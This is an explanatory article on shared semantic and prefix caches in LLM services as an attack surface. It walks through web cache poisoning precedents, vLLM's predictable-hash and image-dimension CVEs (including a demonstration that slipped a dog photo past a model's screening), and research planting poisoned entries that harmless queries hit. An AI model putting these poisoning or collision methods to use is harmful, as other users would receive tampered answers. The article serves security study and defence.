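# Shared Adaptation Caches as an Attack Surface: How One User's Input Can Change What Another User Receives

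## What a shared cache stores and how a later user receives it

A shared adaptation cache stores work that an AI service has done for some users and reuses for others whose requests match. The stored work can be a finished answer, a passage of text that helped the model answer, or a small set of trained weights that changes how the model behaves.

AWS's *Overview of semantic caching* uses the example of a company's IT helpdesk chatbot. One employee asks "How do I install the VPN app on my laptop?" and the chatbot sends a reply written by a large language model (LLM) and stores a copy. Later a colleague asks for "Steps to get VPN working on my computer". The two questions share few words, but the software rates them as close enough in meaning to send the colleague the stored answer without calling the LLM again. Reusing a good answer saves the company some money and the colleague a few seconds.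 But if something in the first employee's request made the answer bad, the colleague receives the same bad answer, which may show no sign that it came from someone else's conversation.

Engineers call this kind of store, which holds model answers and matches them by meaning, a semantic cache.

### From request to removal

The system first computes a value called the cache key from the request and uses it to find earlier work. A web cache typically builds its key from the page's address and reuses a stored copy only when the two keys are identical. This works poorly for ordinary language because people seldom word a question the same way twice. In *SemanticALLI* (2026), a study of caching for AI agents, none of 500 test prompts exactly matched an earlier one, but 194 matched by similarity. A semantic cache therefore uses an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text, as its key and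 searches for a stored key close to the new one. In *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues define two prompts as matching when the similarity of their keys is at or above a set threshold.

When the search finds such a key, the request is a hit, and the system returns what it stored under that key without running the model. Otherwise the request is a miss, so the model generates a new answer and the system saves it in a new cache entry. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry as the text of the question, its embedding and the answer. The first user to ask a question therefore adds an entry to the cache just by asking, and later users who ask something similar receive the answer stored in it.

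Much of the research on semantic caches uses GPTCache, an open-source library that Bang (2023) introduced in *GPTCache*. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* that its lookup has two phases. First, an embedding model picks out a handful of the nearest stored questions, which is quick but rough. A second, slower model then scores each of them against the new question. If the best score reaches the threshold, which is 0.8 by default, the user gets the stored answer.

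In a demonstration from GPTCache's *How to better configure your cache* (2023), the question "what's github" took 12.23 seconds to answer. A reworded version took 0.64 seconds and returned the same text word for word. With a stricter model in the second phase, another rewording missed the cache, took 33 seconds and produced a different answer, although a person would probably have accepted the stored one.

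Entries leave the cache when it fills up or when their time limit expires. GPTCache holds 1,000 entries by default. When full, it removes a fifth of them, starting with the least recently used, so an entry that keeps getting hits tends to survive. Operators can choose to remove the oldest entries first instead. Some cloud services also set a time limit, which can be very short. Wu and colleagues report that entries in Alibaba's semantic cache expire after 10 seconds by default. These settings determine how long an entry created by one user can keep reaching others.

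### Embeddings, cosine similarity and the threshold

An embedding model is itself a neural network, trained so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists of numbers. "King" and "queen" end up near each other, in the example that Gill, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *MeanCache*, give, because both words refer to royalty. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers, often several hundred or more. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. For embeddings a and b it is

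cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are the lengths of the arrows, and θ is the angle between them. The value is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose a cache uses two-dimensional embeddings and holds one entry, with the key (1, 0), and its cosine similarity threshold is 0.8. A request whose embedding is 20 degrees from the key, at about (0.94, 0.34), has a similarity of 0.94, so it hits. A second request 40 degrees from the key, at about (0.77, 0.64), has a similarity of 0.77, so it misses and the model generates a new answer. The cutoff is about 37 degrees, the angle whose cosine is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.75, the default that Wu and colleagues give for AWS, the cutoff would be about 41 degrees and the second request would also hit.

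The miss added a second entry at 40 degrees. Suppose a third request arrives at 60 degrees. It is far from the first entry (similarity 0.5) but only 20 degrees from the second, so it hits the second, and what the third user receives depends on what the second user asked.

The similarity calculation compares the new question with a stored question and ignores the stored answer. In an example from Zhang, Yao and colleagues, two people ask for the tallest mountain in the Alps and the cache has stored "the Matterhorn". The questions match perfectly, but the answer is wrong because Mont Blanc is taller. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) gives an example in which the model makes no mistake. A question about pausing a subscription scores as very similar to one about cancelling it, but the correct answer about pausing would be wrong for someone who wants to cancel.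 A hit whose stored entry is wrong for the new request is an invalid hit.

How often this happens in traffic without an attacker depends on the threshold, though less simply than one might expect. AWS's *Impact and benchmarks* reports results for 63,796 chatbot queries streamed through an initially empty cache. The last column below multiplies the hit rate by the share of hits that returned wrong answers.

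| Threshold | Requests served from the cache | Stored answers that were right | Wrong stored answers, as a share of all requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 23.5% | 92.1% | 1.9% |
| 0.95 | 56.0% | 92.6% | 4.1% |
| 0.90 | 74.5% | 92.3% | 5.7% |
| 0.80 | 87.6% | 91.8% | 7.2% |
| 0.75 | 90.3% | 91.2% | 7.9% |
| 0.50 | 94.3% | 87.5% | 11.8% |

The hit rates are high because the dataset contains many deliberate paraphrases of the same questions. The third column shows that the accuracy of stored answers hardly changes between thresholds of 0.75 and 0.99, so a strict threshold reduces wrong answers mainly by serving fewer stored answers. Some of the remaining 8% may be noise in the scoring. Xin and Abouelseoud, who used most of the same dataset, had people check its labels and found them unreliable at high similarity. They report worse results for a loose fixed threshold, with wrong answers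 on 11 to 34% of requests across their benchmarks, but warn that the same noise inflates these figures.

Whether a higher threshold makes matching stricter or looser depends on the product. In Azure API Management, a Microsoft product that companies put in front of their models, a lower number requires a closer match. Microsoft's *llm semantic cache lookup policy* recommends starting at 0.05 and warns that values above 0.2 may cause mismatches. An operator who reused the value 0.8 from GPTCache would get a very permissive cache.

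### Answers, context and adapters

A bad entry's effect on a user depends heavily on what the system stores under the key, because that determines whether a model evaluates the stored item before it reaches the user.

When a cache stores finished answers, the text goes straight from the store to the user without passing through a model. Besides chat replies, Wu and colleagues list program code, database queries and the actions of AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with other software) among the things that semantic caches hold. In the agent systems that Zhang, Liu and colleagues studied, a cache hit makes the agent carry out a stored plan without a new call to the model.

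Retrieved context is material that the system looks up and gives the model with the question: documents, database records, or an agent's notes from earlier sessions. *KGCache* (2026) caches this kind of material. It answers questions from a knowledge graph, a database of facts about linked entities, and stores the part of the graph that it fetched for an earlier question. The model still writes a new answer each time, so it reads the stored item before the user sees a result and has some room to cope with a poor match. On one of the two question sets in *KGCache*, some of the reused context differed from what a fresh search would have fetched at every threshold that produced hits by similarity. Even so, at the strict threshold chosen for that set, answer quality stayed within 1.2 percentage points of the same system without a cache. Zhang, Yao and colleagues rate the poisoning of stored answers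 as more severe than the poisoning of retrieved documents because the model reads retrieved documents before answering and so has a chance to notice a problem. However, a model that copes with somewhat irrelevant facts may not cope with false ones written to mislead it.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues use the term "semantic KV cache" for an in-between case. This cache stores the internal numbers a model computed while processing an earlier prompt, so the model can reuse them for a similar prompt.

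Adapters need more explanation. A language model's behaviour comes from large tables of numbers, its weights, and retraining all of them for each task or customer is expensive. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers published in 2021, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

W + BA

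in its place, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. Their product has the same shape as W but takes far fewer numbers to specify. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096, about 16.8 million numbers, a B with eight columns and an A with eight rows come to 65,536 numbers between them, or 0.4% as many. That small pair is the adapter. A service can keep a pool of adapters for one model, pick among them for each request (in some designs by similarity), and add the chosen one to the fixed weights. Adapters can come from training done in advance, or from test-time training, in which the system updates weights while it is in use.

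An adapter becomes part of the model, so the model cannot read it as it reads a document. A harmful adapter therefore alters the same judgement that the model might have used to catch a harmful document. The model still runs afresh on every request, and the operator can inspect its output. Researchers have tested shared caches of answers extensively, both on commercial services and in the laboratory, but the evidence on shared adapters is partial.

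### Who shares a cache, and why

The first reason to cache responses is money, since model providers mostly charge by the amount of text and every hit avoids a charge. In AWS's test, a threshold of 0.75 cut the daily bill from $49.50 to $6.80 and the average wait from 4.35 seconds to 0.51. Bang put the speedup on a hit at two to ten times. GPTCache's documentation adds that providers limit how many requests a customer may send in a given period, and that a cache lets the customer answer more requests within that limit.

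None of this requires different people to share one cache. The usual argument for sharing, which Wu and colleagues treat as basic to the design, is that one person seldom asks a similar question twice, while a large group does so constantly. However, Gill and colleagues had 20 regular ChatGPT users, including professors and graduate students, run a script over their own histories, about 27,000 queries in all, and found that on average 31% of a person's queries closely resembled an earlier one by the same person. Based on that finding, they built MeanCache, which keeps a separate cache on each user's device. The sample was small and partly academic, and the histories covered 332 days on average, or about four queries per person per day. A cache that deletes its entries after 10 seconds would catch few of those repeats from one person, but it could catch many from a large group asking about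 the same news story. Sharing is therefore most useful where traffic is heavy and entries are short-lived. Elsewhere, an operator may lose less than expected by keeping users' caches separate.

The large cloud companies all offer the technique. Wu and colleagues tested versions from AWS, Azure and Alibaba (Higress), and Google Cloud's *Get started with semantic caching policies* describes a similar feature in Apigee. When a business such as a bank or a shop turns the feature on for its chatbot, the chatbot's users share a cache with one another, probably without knowing it. They do not share it with other firms' customers on the same cloud, so Wu and colleagues could run their cloud experiments inside their own application without affecting anyone else's users. Microsoft offers businesses an optional setting that divides the cache further, by user or by group.

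It therefore helps to ask who can cause any such system to write an entry, what the key contains, and who can receive the entry. In the simplest version of the VPN chatbot, anyone who can type a question can cause a write. The key may contain less than the model received when it generated the answer, since GPTCache's sample code uses only the last message of a conversation and Microsoft recommends leaving the operator's standing instructions out of the comparison. The entry can go to any employee whose question is similar enough to match it, unless the company has divided the cache.

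## Web cache poisoning and inputs missing from the key

Websites have had a version of this problem since the early 2000s, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it in AI systems comes from web security.

A web cache sits between a site's visitors and the server that builds its pages. Large sites often rent theirs from a content delivery network (CDN), a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai that runs caches in many cities. A browser requesting a page sends the address and a set of headers, which are short labelled lines that give the browser's name and version, the user's preferred language, cookies and so on. Two visitors' requests are almost never identical, so the cache builds its key from a few parts, typically the site's name and the rest of the address. *Web Cache Overflow* (Golinelli, Onarlioglu and Crispo, 2026) calls those parts keyed and everything else in the request unkeyed.

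The server receives the whole request and may use any of it. In *Practical Web Cache Poisoning* (2018), James Kettle gives a harmless example of a site that chooses its language from a cookie that is not in the key. If a Polish reader opens a page first, the cache stores the Polish version and the next English reader gets it too. Any other change that an unkeyed input makes to the page will spread in the same way, whether or not it is deliberate. In web cache poisoning, an attacker sends a request whose unkeyed part causes the server to produce a harmful page. The cache saves that page and sends it to everyone whose request has the same key, until the entry expires or the cache removes it.

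Golinelli (2026), in *Security Implications of Web Caching*, his doctoral thesis, states the condition that a safe cache has to meet: any two requests that share an entry must be equivalent as far as the application is concerned. Write k(r) for the key of a request r, and f(r) for the response the server would give it. Then caching is safe if

k(r₁) = k(r₂) implies f(r₁) ≈ f(r₂),

where ≈ means that either response would do for both requests. The two readers' requests break this rule because they have the same key but need different pages.

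### Kettle's 2018 attacks on real sites

A shared cache can make a server's mishandling of an unusual header dangerous to other users, because the cache can send them the response to an attacker's request. Without a cache, such a fault seemed to endanger only the person who sent the header, since an attacker has no reliable way to make a stranger's browser send it. Kettle, who leads research at PortSwigger, a company that makes software for testing website security, wrote in 2018 that cache poisoning had long been a "theoretical" threat, useful mostly for scaring developers into fixing faults that nobody could exploit. He suspects that he found such faults so easily because developers were indifferent to them.

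His first example was the home page of Red Hat, a software company. A machine that relays a request to a server may add a forwarding header recording the site name the visitor originally asked for. Red Hat's server trusted this header and copied its value into a web address inside the page, but the cache left the header out of the key. Kettle sent a request with a harmless script in the header, and the server put the script into the page. He then requested the same page without the header and got the altered copy from the cache. He used a variant of the page's address that ordinary visitors would never request. If he had used the normal address, the browsers of visitors served by that cache would have run the script. The attack required no password or access to Red Hat's systems.

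The harm the same fault could do depended on how the server used the header. On the US government's data.gov, the header set where pages fetched their translations from, so an attacker could supply his own. GoodHire's website ran on HubSpot, a platform that hosts many companies' sites and used the header to choose which customer's page to return. Kettle could open a HubSpot account, create a page there and have the cache deliver it to GoodHire's visitors. He notes that such misrouting is particularly common where one system handles requests for many customers, which is also how many AI services work.

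The attack could have reached the most people through Firefox, which regularly fetched a list of "recipes", instructions for installing extensions that Mozilla used for research and marketing. The forwarding header could change the addresses in this list, so tens of millions of daily users could have fetched recipes from Kettle's own server. Mozilla signed its recipes cryptographically, so he could not have installed a malicious extension this way, but he could have resent old, genuine recipes. Mozilla fixed the fault in under 24 hours and paid him $1,000 after some disagreement about how serious it was.

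The key also determines who receives a poisoned page. One site that Kettle tested included the browser version in its key, so a page poisoned by a request labeled as Firefox 60 would reach only Firefox 60 users. This limits the attack's reach, but Kettle points out that it could also help an attacker target a particular person or hide the page from the site's own monitoring team. PortSwigger's *Web cache poisoning* describes the impact as ranging from none to massive, depending on how many people visit the page while the entry lasts. The attacker's request also has to miss the cache, since a hit would only return the page already stored.

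Kettle found two obscure headers that made a server ignore the address in the request and return a different page. He first noticed them on sites built with Drupal, a popular publishing system. Drupal had inherited the code that handled them from Symfony, a programming framework, which had taken it from another framework, Zend. A huge number of applications therefore accepted these headers without their developers' knowledge, so site owners could hardly guard against them. The three projects disabled the headers in a coordinated release in August 2018.

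### Keys altered or misread by the cache

Kettle (2020) showed in *Web Cache Entanglement* that a cache can be poisoned even if its key includes every input that affects the page. He examined two parts of a request that are almost always in the key, the site's name and the line containing the address. If caches copied these into the key unchanged, an attacker could not use them for poisoning, because victims would have to send the same harmful value themselves. But caches often process them first, which can give two different requests the same key.

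Some caches leave parts of the address out of the key. Cloudflare's and Fastly's left out the port, an optional number after the site's name that directs the request to a particular service on the server. One site Kettle tested repeated the port when it redirected visitors to its home page, so a single request with a dead port number could send later visitors to an address that didn't respond. Fastly fixed this and Cloudflare declined to. On an online newspaper, the cache left everything after the question mark out of the key, and Kettle could have taken control of every page on the site. The same omission had hidden the fault from other testers, because the cache returned the same stored page whatever they put after the question mark, and the site seemed to ignore that part of the address.

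Other caches standardize the address before computing the key. The Firefox update server used nginx, which decoded special characters in the address to compute the key but passed the original address on to the server behind it. When a request contained one character in encoded form, that second server replied with a redirect to Mozilla's home page. The cache would have stored this reply under the key of a genuine update request. According to Kettle, this could have stopped Firefox updates worldwide, and those updates often contain urgent security fixes.

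At GitHub, where programmers share code, the cache built its key from the address and ignored the body of the request, but the server also accepted values from the body. Kettle could use this to alter the page for reporting abuse so that people who tried to report his profile would report an innocent user instead. GitHub paid him $10,000.

The flaw in Akamai's caches was that they joined the parts of the key into one string without reliably marking where each part ended. In a simplified example, "ab" followed by "c" gives the same string as "a" followed by "bc". Two requests with quite different contents could therefore produce the same key. Cloudflare told Kettle that such collisions were theoretically possible on its system too, and then prevented them by marking the boundaries.

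The 2018 attacks exploited inputs that k leaves out, whereas most of the 2020 attacks exploited the way k transforms the inputs it includes. Both kinds violate the safety condition because two requests have equal keys but need different responses. An operator who checks only which inputs are in the key will miss the second kind.

Kettle also poisoned one site, Adobe's blog, by accident. Some web applications have an internal cache that stores page fragments, often with no real key. He sent the blog a test request with an unusual address to keep the result away from real visitors, but the altered fragment appeared on every page, including the home page. He could not undo it, but Adobe's security team resolved the problem in under 20 minutes. This is probably the closest web precedent for AI systems that reuse pieces of context, because the stored fragment reached pages that had little to do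 with the request that created it.

### Poisoning and deception

In web cache poisoning, the attacker writes a cache entry that other people read. In web cache deception, which Omer Gil introduced in 2017, the victim's request puts a private page into the cache and the attacker reads it.

In a typical case Golinelli describes, the attacker sends the victim a link that the server interprets as the victim's profile page and the cache interprets as a public file, such as a style sheet. When the logged-in victim clicks the link, the server returns the profile, and the cache stores it because files of that type are normally the same for everyone. The attacker then opens the same link and receives the stored profile. Web cache deception therefore violates confidentiality, while poisoning violates the integrity of what users receive.

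Some sites have both faults. At a large American payment processor, the server unsafely copied a forwarding header into its pages, and a deception fault let an attacker get the resulting page cached. An AI cache could leak private information in a similar way without any attacker, if it matched one user's question to an answer containing another user's personal details.

### How common the faults still are

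In *Internet's Invisible Enemy* (2024), published six years after Kettle's first paper, Liang, Chen and colleagues looked for poisoning faults on live websites. According to Golinelli's summary, they found 172 vulnerable sites in the top 1,000 of Tranco, a ranking of popular websites.

Golinelli's own test gave a far lower rate, 45 of 39,067 sites, or about 0.1%. But he tested for only one kind of poisoning, which makes later visitors' browsers reject a page, and he checked only each site's home and login pages. The study by Liang and colleagues is the better guide to how common poisoning is among the biggest sites, although smaller sites with simpler set-ups may be less vulnerable.

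Golinelli reports that 1,188 of 10,000 popular sites were vulnerable to web cache deception. One customer-service platform that many companies had built into their sites accounted for 456 of them, and 57 of those 456 also had other deception flaws.

Operators also make the opposite mistake of putting too much in the key, which causes problems even when matching is exact. Golinelli and colleagues found that 3,600 of 4,000 popular sites with cacheable content keyed at least one item on a part of the request that made no difference to it. An attacker can then make the cache store many copies of the same item under different keys, which pushes out the entries that visitors want. In a laboratory test with nginx, this cut the hit rate from 55% to 7%. Eviction can also help with poisoning, because a popular page is nearly always in the cache and an attacker seldom gets a miss on it until something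 removes the stored copy.

### From exact keys to similar ones

A semantic cache has the same basic weakness as a web cache, because strangers share the storage and, in the simplest design, nothing checks whether an entry written for one user suits the others. Its key can also omit parts of the request that affect the answer. These unkeyed inputs may include the earlier conversation or the operator's standing instructions.

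A language model also makes it easier for a user to influence what the cache stores. A visitor's header could put a script into Red Hat's page only because the server had a fault, whereas a model's answer is supposed to depend on what the user writes. But a poisoned web page can run code in the visitor's browser, while a stored text answer can usually only mislead its reader, unless it contains instructions that an AI agent or other software carries out.

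Semantic caches differ from web caches most in how they match requests. All of Kettle's keyed attacks, including the elaborate ones from 2020, needed two requests with identical final keys. An operator who discovered a missing input could add it to the key, and requests that differed in that input would no longer share an entry. A semantic cache lets two requests share an entry if their embeddings are close enough. This would be safe only if every pair of requests that close could use the same answer, but the questions about pausing and cancelling a subscription are that close and need different answers. Adding a missing input to the embedded text may change the embedding too little to turn a hit into a miss. An attacker may not need an unkeyed input, since harmful text can be part of the key as long as the embedding stays close enough to those of other people's questions.

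Exact matching also divides requests into separate groups, because if A and B share a key, and B and C share a key, then A and C do too. Similarity matching doesn't guarantee this. With a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8, an embedding at 30 degrees matches those at 0 and 60 degrees, but those two don't match each other. The operator of a semantic cache therefore has no fixed groups of requests to check one by one.

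## Key collisions, from exact hashes to similarity matching

Systems that match requests exactly often compare short keys instead of whole requests. Each key is the output of a hash function h, which turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. Two different inputs x and y collide when h(x) = h(y). Collisions must exist because there are more possible inputs than outputs, but a good hash function makes them extremely hard to find. If a cache checks only the hash, users whose requests collide get the same entry.

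Collisions are hard to find partly because of the avalanche effect, in which a small change to the input changes the whole output in a way that looks random. Zhang, Liu and colleagues cite a strict version of this rule from 1985, under which flipping one bit (a single 0 or 1) of the input flips each bit of the output with a probability of 50%. In the usual computer encoding, "hello" and "Hello" differ by one bit. SHA-256, a standard hash function with a 256-bit output, gives a result starting with 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". An attacker who wants a particular output therefore can't start from a similar input and make small corrections, because getting closer to the right input doesn't make the output more similar to the target.

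### A predictable hash in vLLM

vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running language models. A model has to process the whole prompt before it can reply, and many prompts open with the same text, such as the operator's standing instructions. vLLM's prefix cache saves the internal numbers that the model computed for an opening and reuses them when another prompt starts in exactly the same way. A semantic KV cache stores numbers of the same kind but matches prompts by similarity. Because vLLM matches exactly, vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* can promise that reuse "won't change model outputs". A collision breaks that promise.

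vLLM first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words with ID numbers, and groups them into blocks, by default of 16 tokens. It then computes

key of block n = h(key of block n − 1, tokens in block n, extras).

Each key includes the one before it, so it represents the whole prompt up to that point. It also includes extras such as hashes of any images and the identity of any adapter in use. An adapter changes the numbers the model computes, so without its identity in the key, a request for one adapter could reuse numbers computed with another.

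Until 2025, h was Python's built-in hash function. The first block has no predecessor, so vLLM used Python's empty value, None, in place of the previous block's key. Before Python 3.12, the hash of None depended on its memory address, which changed from run to run. That version made the hash constant. Python also doesn't randomize the hashes of whole numbers such as token IDs, so anyone could then compute a vLLM server's keys on their own computer.

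This flaw is listed as CVE-2025-25183 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to the advisory, which Luxembourg's computer incident centre republished as CIRCL's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), someone who knew the prompts in use could deliberately store an entry under a colliding key. A later user's reply would then be based on the model's processing of a different text. OSV's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025), from a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw's severity as low, at 2.6 out of 10. The developers fixed it in version 0.7.2 by choosing a new starting value each time vLLM runs. NVD's *CVE-2025-25183*, the US government's record, lists no workaround for people who don't upgrade.

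The advisory estimates that an accidental collision would happen about once every trillion requests. It assumes that the cache holds 50,000 messages, that the average prompt length is 300 (presumably tokens), and that the hash spreads its outputs evenly. A formula from Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Cache Me, Catch You*, gives the same result. A 64-bit hash has 2⁶⁴ possible outputs, or about 18 billion billion. A prompt of 300 tokens fills 18.75 blocks on average, so 50,000 messages come to 937,500 stored keys, and each new message has 18.75 chances to match one of them. The expected number of messages before a collision is

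2⁶⁴ / (18.75 × 937,500) ≈ 1.05 trillion.

This applies only to accidental collisions. Wu, Ying and colleagues found a deliberate collision in about 30 minutes on two processor cores, at a cost of about five cents. On their own test server, they used it to replace part of the operator's instructions with their own. Python's hash function spreads its outputs well enough for ordinary use, but an attacker can run its steps backwards to find collisions faster. To be secure, a hash function must also be hard to reverse. Wu, Ying and colleagues estimate that finding any colliding pair for SHA-256 would take about 2¹²⁸ computations. At a billion billion computations per second, that would take about ten trillion years.

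The attack costs five cents, but the attacker must also know the exact target prompt and share a server with the victims. As in web cache poisoning, the attacker's request must arrive while the genuine entry is absent. These requirements help explain a severity score that otherwise looks low.

vLLM added SHA-256 as an option in version 0.8.3 and advised operators to use it when several customers share a server. It slows processing by 100 to 200 billionths of a second per token, or about 6 milliseconds for a prompt of 50,000 tokens. Since version 0.11 it has been the default, although operators can still choose a faster and weaker hash. Wu, Ying and colleagues found weak hashes in other programs that run language models too, including ByteDance's AIBrix and Alibaba's rtp-llm.

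### Image dimensions missing from the key

vLLM's handling of images had a different flaw, CVE-2025-46722, which became public in May 2025. A computer can hold an image as one long list of pixel values, but it needs to know the width to tell where each row ends. Six pixels that alternate between black and white make vertical stripes in rows of two and a checkerboard in rows of three. vLLM hashed only the list. In the example from OSV's *GHSA-c65p-x677-fgj6* (2025), an image of 30x100 pixels and one of 100x30 could share a key because both contain the same 3,000 values in the same order.

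vLLM also left out the colour table that some image formats use. In these formats each pixel is a number that refers to a colour in the table, so two images with the same numbers and different tables can look nothing alike. Video had a similar problem with its dimensions. Audio did not, because vLLM loads it as a simple one-dimensional list.

The image flaw is a missing-input flaw like those Kettle found on websites. An image's dimensions affect what the model sees, but they were not part of the key. GitLab's *CVE-2025-46722* (2025) classifies it as an "Incomplete Comparison with Missing Factors". A stronger hash function would not have helped. According to Wu, Ying and colleagues, vLLM already used a cryptographic one, BLAKE3, for images, but every hash function gives the same output when it receives the same input. One can write a cache key as

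k(r) = h(s(r)),

where s selects parts of the request r and arranges them into a string of data, and h hashes that string. The predictable hash was a fault in h, and the missing dimensions were a fault in s. Text can lose information in s as well. Some tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, replace any word containing an unfamiliar character with the same "unknown" token, so two different prompts can produce identical lists.

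Wu, Ying and colleagues demonstrated the image flaw with a model that screened photos for an imaginary cat lovers' club and had to reject dogs. They first sent a dog photo whose dimensions they had changed, which scrambled the picture so that the model found no dog. When they sent the original photo, vLLM reused its work on the scrambled one, and the photo passed the screening. They tried this on one photo and did not measure a success rate.

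Version 0.9.0 fixed the flaw, which had been present since 0.7.0. The flaw's severity score of 4.2 reflects a small loss of confidentiality and availability, but no loss of integrity. That is hard to reconcile with Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46722*, which states that the flaw "allows an attacker to poison the cache".

### Similarity keys as fuzzy hashes

Both vLLM flaws had clean fixes because a prefix cache never needs two different prompts to share a key. A semantic cache saves money only when differently worded requests share an entry, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe its key as a fuzzy hash, which gives similar inputs the same or nearly the same output.

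They give two rules for deciding whether prompts p₁ and p₂ match. Caches of finished answers generally use a threshold:

p₁ and p₂ match if sim(f(p₁), f(p₂)) ≥ τ,

where f is the embedding model, sim is a measure of similarity such as cosine similarity, and τ is the threshold. Semantic KV caches often use locality-sensitive hashing instead:

p₁ and p₂ match if ℓ(f(p₁)) = ℓ(f(p₂)),

where ℓ gives each embedding a short label. A common way to make the label is to cut the space of embeddings with several flat surfaces through its centre, placed at random, and to record which side of each surface the embedding is on. With eight surfaces the label has eight bits. Two embeddings separated by an angle of θ degrees fall on the same side of one random surface with probability 1 − θ/180, so they share the whole label with probability (1 − θ/180)⁸. This is about 80% at 5 degrees, 13% at 40 degrees and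 0.4% at 90 degrees. Some close pairs miss because a surface happens to run between them, and some distant pairs hit.

The name "fuzzy hash" fits locality-sensitive hashing well because it sorts requests into fixed groups. The threshold rule forms no such groups, so the name fits it more loosely. Both methods should still match a request after a small change, which the avalanche effect would prevent. Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that a semantic cache has to trade performance, which depends on nearby requests matching, against resistance to collisions.

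The conflict rules out the fix that worked for vLLM's prefix cache. If an operator applied SHA-256 to the embeddings, the slightest difference in wording would produce an unrelated key. Almost nothing but exact repeats would hit the cache, and those are rare.

The argument alone does not prove that semantic caches are unsafe. If an embedding model placed two requests close together exactly when the same answer suited both, a cache would have many collisions but no invalid hits. The danger depends on how far real embedding models fall short of this, and on whether an attacker can write a harmful request that the model places near a harmless one. Both questions require experiments. On the second, Zhang, Liu and colleagues got more than 80% of harmless test questions to hit an entry they had planted in a cache of answers.

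### A lower bound on invalid hits

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how often hits are invalid:

Pr(invalid, given a hit) ≥ 1 − Pr(stored answer is right) / Pr(hit).

Here Pr(stored answer is right) is the share of all requests, both hits and misses, for which the stored answer would be correct. The result is for a single stored answer, but the same reasoning works for a whole cache if "the stored answer" means the one the system would pick for each request.

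Suppose the stored answer is correct for 40 of every 100 requests and the cache returns it for 50. Even if those 50 hits include all 40 requests it is correct for, the other 10 are wrong. At least 20% of hits are therefore invalid, which agrees with 1 − 0.4/0.5. The proof uses only the fact that correct hits can't outnumber the requests for which the stored answer is correct.

Measurements by Xin and Abouelseoud show that the bound is close to the actual share of invalid hits when nearly every request hits. Their test system stored every request, whether it hit or missed, so the nearest stored question for each new request was the same at every threshold. On chatbot questions with a threshold of 0.80, 99.7% of requests hit and 11.4% of all requests received a wrong answer. The stored answer was therefore right for between 88.3% and 88.6% of requests, depending on how many of the few misses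 it would have answered correctly. The bound puts the share of invalid hits at 11.1% or more, and the measured share was 11.4%.

At a threshold of 0.99 only 36.1% of requests hit. Dividing 88.3% by 36.1% gives about 2.4, so the bound is a negative number and gives no information. Yet 2.68% of all requests still received a wrong answer, which is about 7.4% of the hits. The bound is therefore no help to a careful operator with a strict threshold, and a negative result does not mean that the cache is safe. (The noise in this dataset's labels affects the measured rate and the bound alike.)

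The proof uses no facts about embeddings, similarity or hashing. It would also hold for a web cache that sends Polish pages to English readers, so it can't show that similarity matching is especially vulnerable. It also describes ordinary traffic and doesn't measure how hard it is to cause a collision deliberately. With vLLM's predictable hash, the chance of an accidental collision was about one in a trillion, but an attacker could produce one in half an hour. A semantic cache could likewise make very few mistakes with honest users and still be easy to poison.

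### Accepted requests and valid requests

Zhang, Yao and colleagues describe accidents and attacks in the same terms, using two sets of requests for each stored entry. The accepted requests are those similar enough to the key for the cache to return the entry. The valid requests are those that the stored answer fully satisfies, including any facts, constraints and instructions in the request. In an ideal cache the two sets are identical. If a request is valid but not accepted, the operator pays for an answer that the cache could have supplied. If a request is accepted but not valid, the result is an invalid hit, which a poisoning attack tries to cause for other users.

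Raising or lowering the threshold changes which requests the cache accepts, but not how they rank by similarity. Suppose the stored question is "How do I cancel my subscription?" and two requests arrive, with similarity scores invented for this example. "How do I pause my subscription?" scores 0.93 and needs a different answer. "I want to stop paying for this" scores 0.85 and could use the stored answer. A threshold of 0.95 rejects both, 0.90 accepts only the wrong one, and 0.80 accepts both. Whenever an invalid request scores at least as high as a valid one, every threshold that accepts the valid request also accepts the invalid one. Giving each entry its own threshold doesn't solve this, because both requests are compared with the same entry.

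Overlaps like this are common in practice. Xin and Abouelseoud report that Atalar and colleagues (2026) tested how well embedding distance separates acceptable from unacceptable reuse in multi-turn conversations. When one acceptable and one unacceptable case were picked at random, the acceptable one had the smaller distance 62% to 74% of the time, depending on the workload, compared with 50% expected by chance.

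Overlap also explains why researchers have struggled to agree on a good threshold. In *GPT Semantic Cache*, Regmi and Pun (2024) tested values from 0.6 to 0.9 and chose 0.8, at which more than 97% of hits were correct and up to 68.8% of requests hit the cache. Later studies adopted that threshold, but Xin and Abouelseoud's results at the same value show that it doesn't carry over to other data and embedding models.

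The same threshold can give very different results. At a threshold of 0.90, Zhang, Yao and colleagues counted only 15.8% of hits as valid on a set of 63,796 chatbot prompts. They found 14.2% of hits valid on search queries and 53.3% on a set of classification tasks. AWS reported that 92.3% of stored answers were right at 0.90 in its own test of 63,796 chatbot queries. Part of the gap may come from how each team judged the answers. But Zhang, Yao and colleagues also used a small embedding model from the E5 family, which tends to give even unrelated texts high similarity scores, so 0.90 was probably a loose threshold for it. An operator who copies a threshold from a paper but uses a different embedding model may get very different results.

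### Information lost in the embedding

A threshold reduces each comparison to one number. Zhang, Yao and colleagues argue that examining both embeddings in full with a better program can help only up to a point, because an embedding summarizes a text in a fixed number of values. The small E5 model turns every text into 384 numbers, whether the text has five words or a hundred. Its training rewards keeping the general meaning, and a short added constraint can change the correct answer while barely changing the embedding. If the embedding loses a detail that affects the answer, no calculation on the embedding can recover it.

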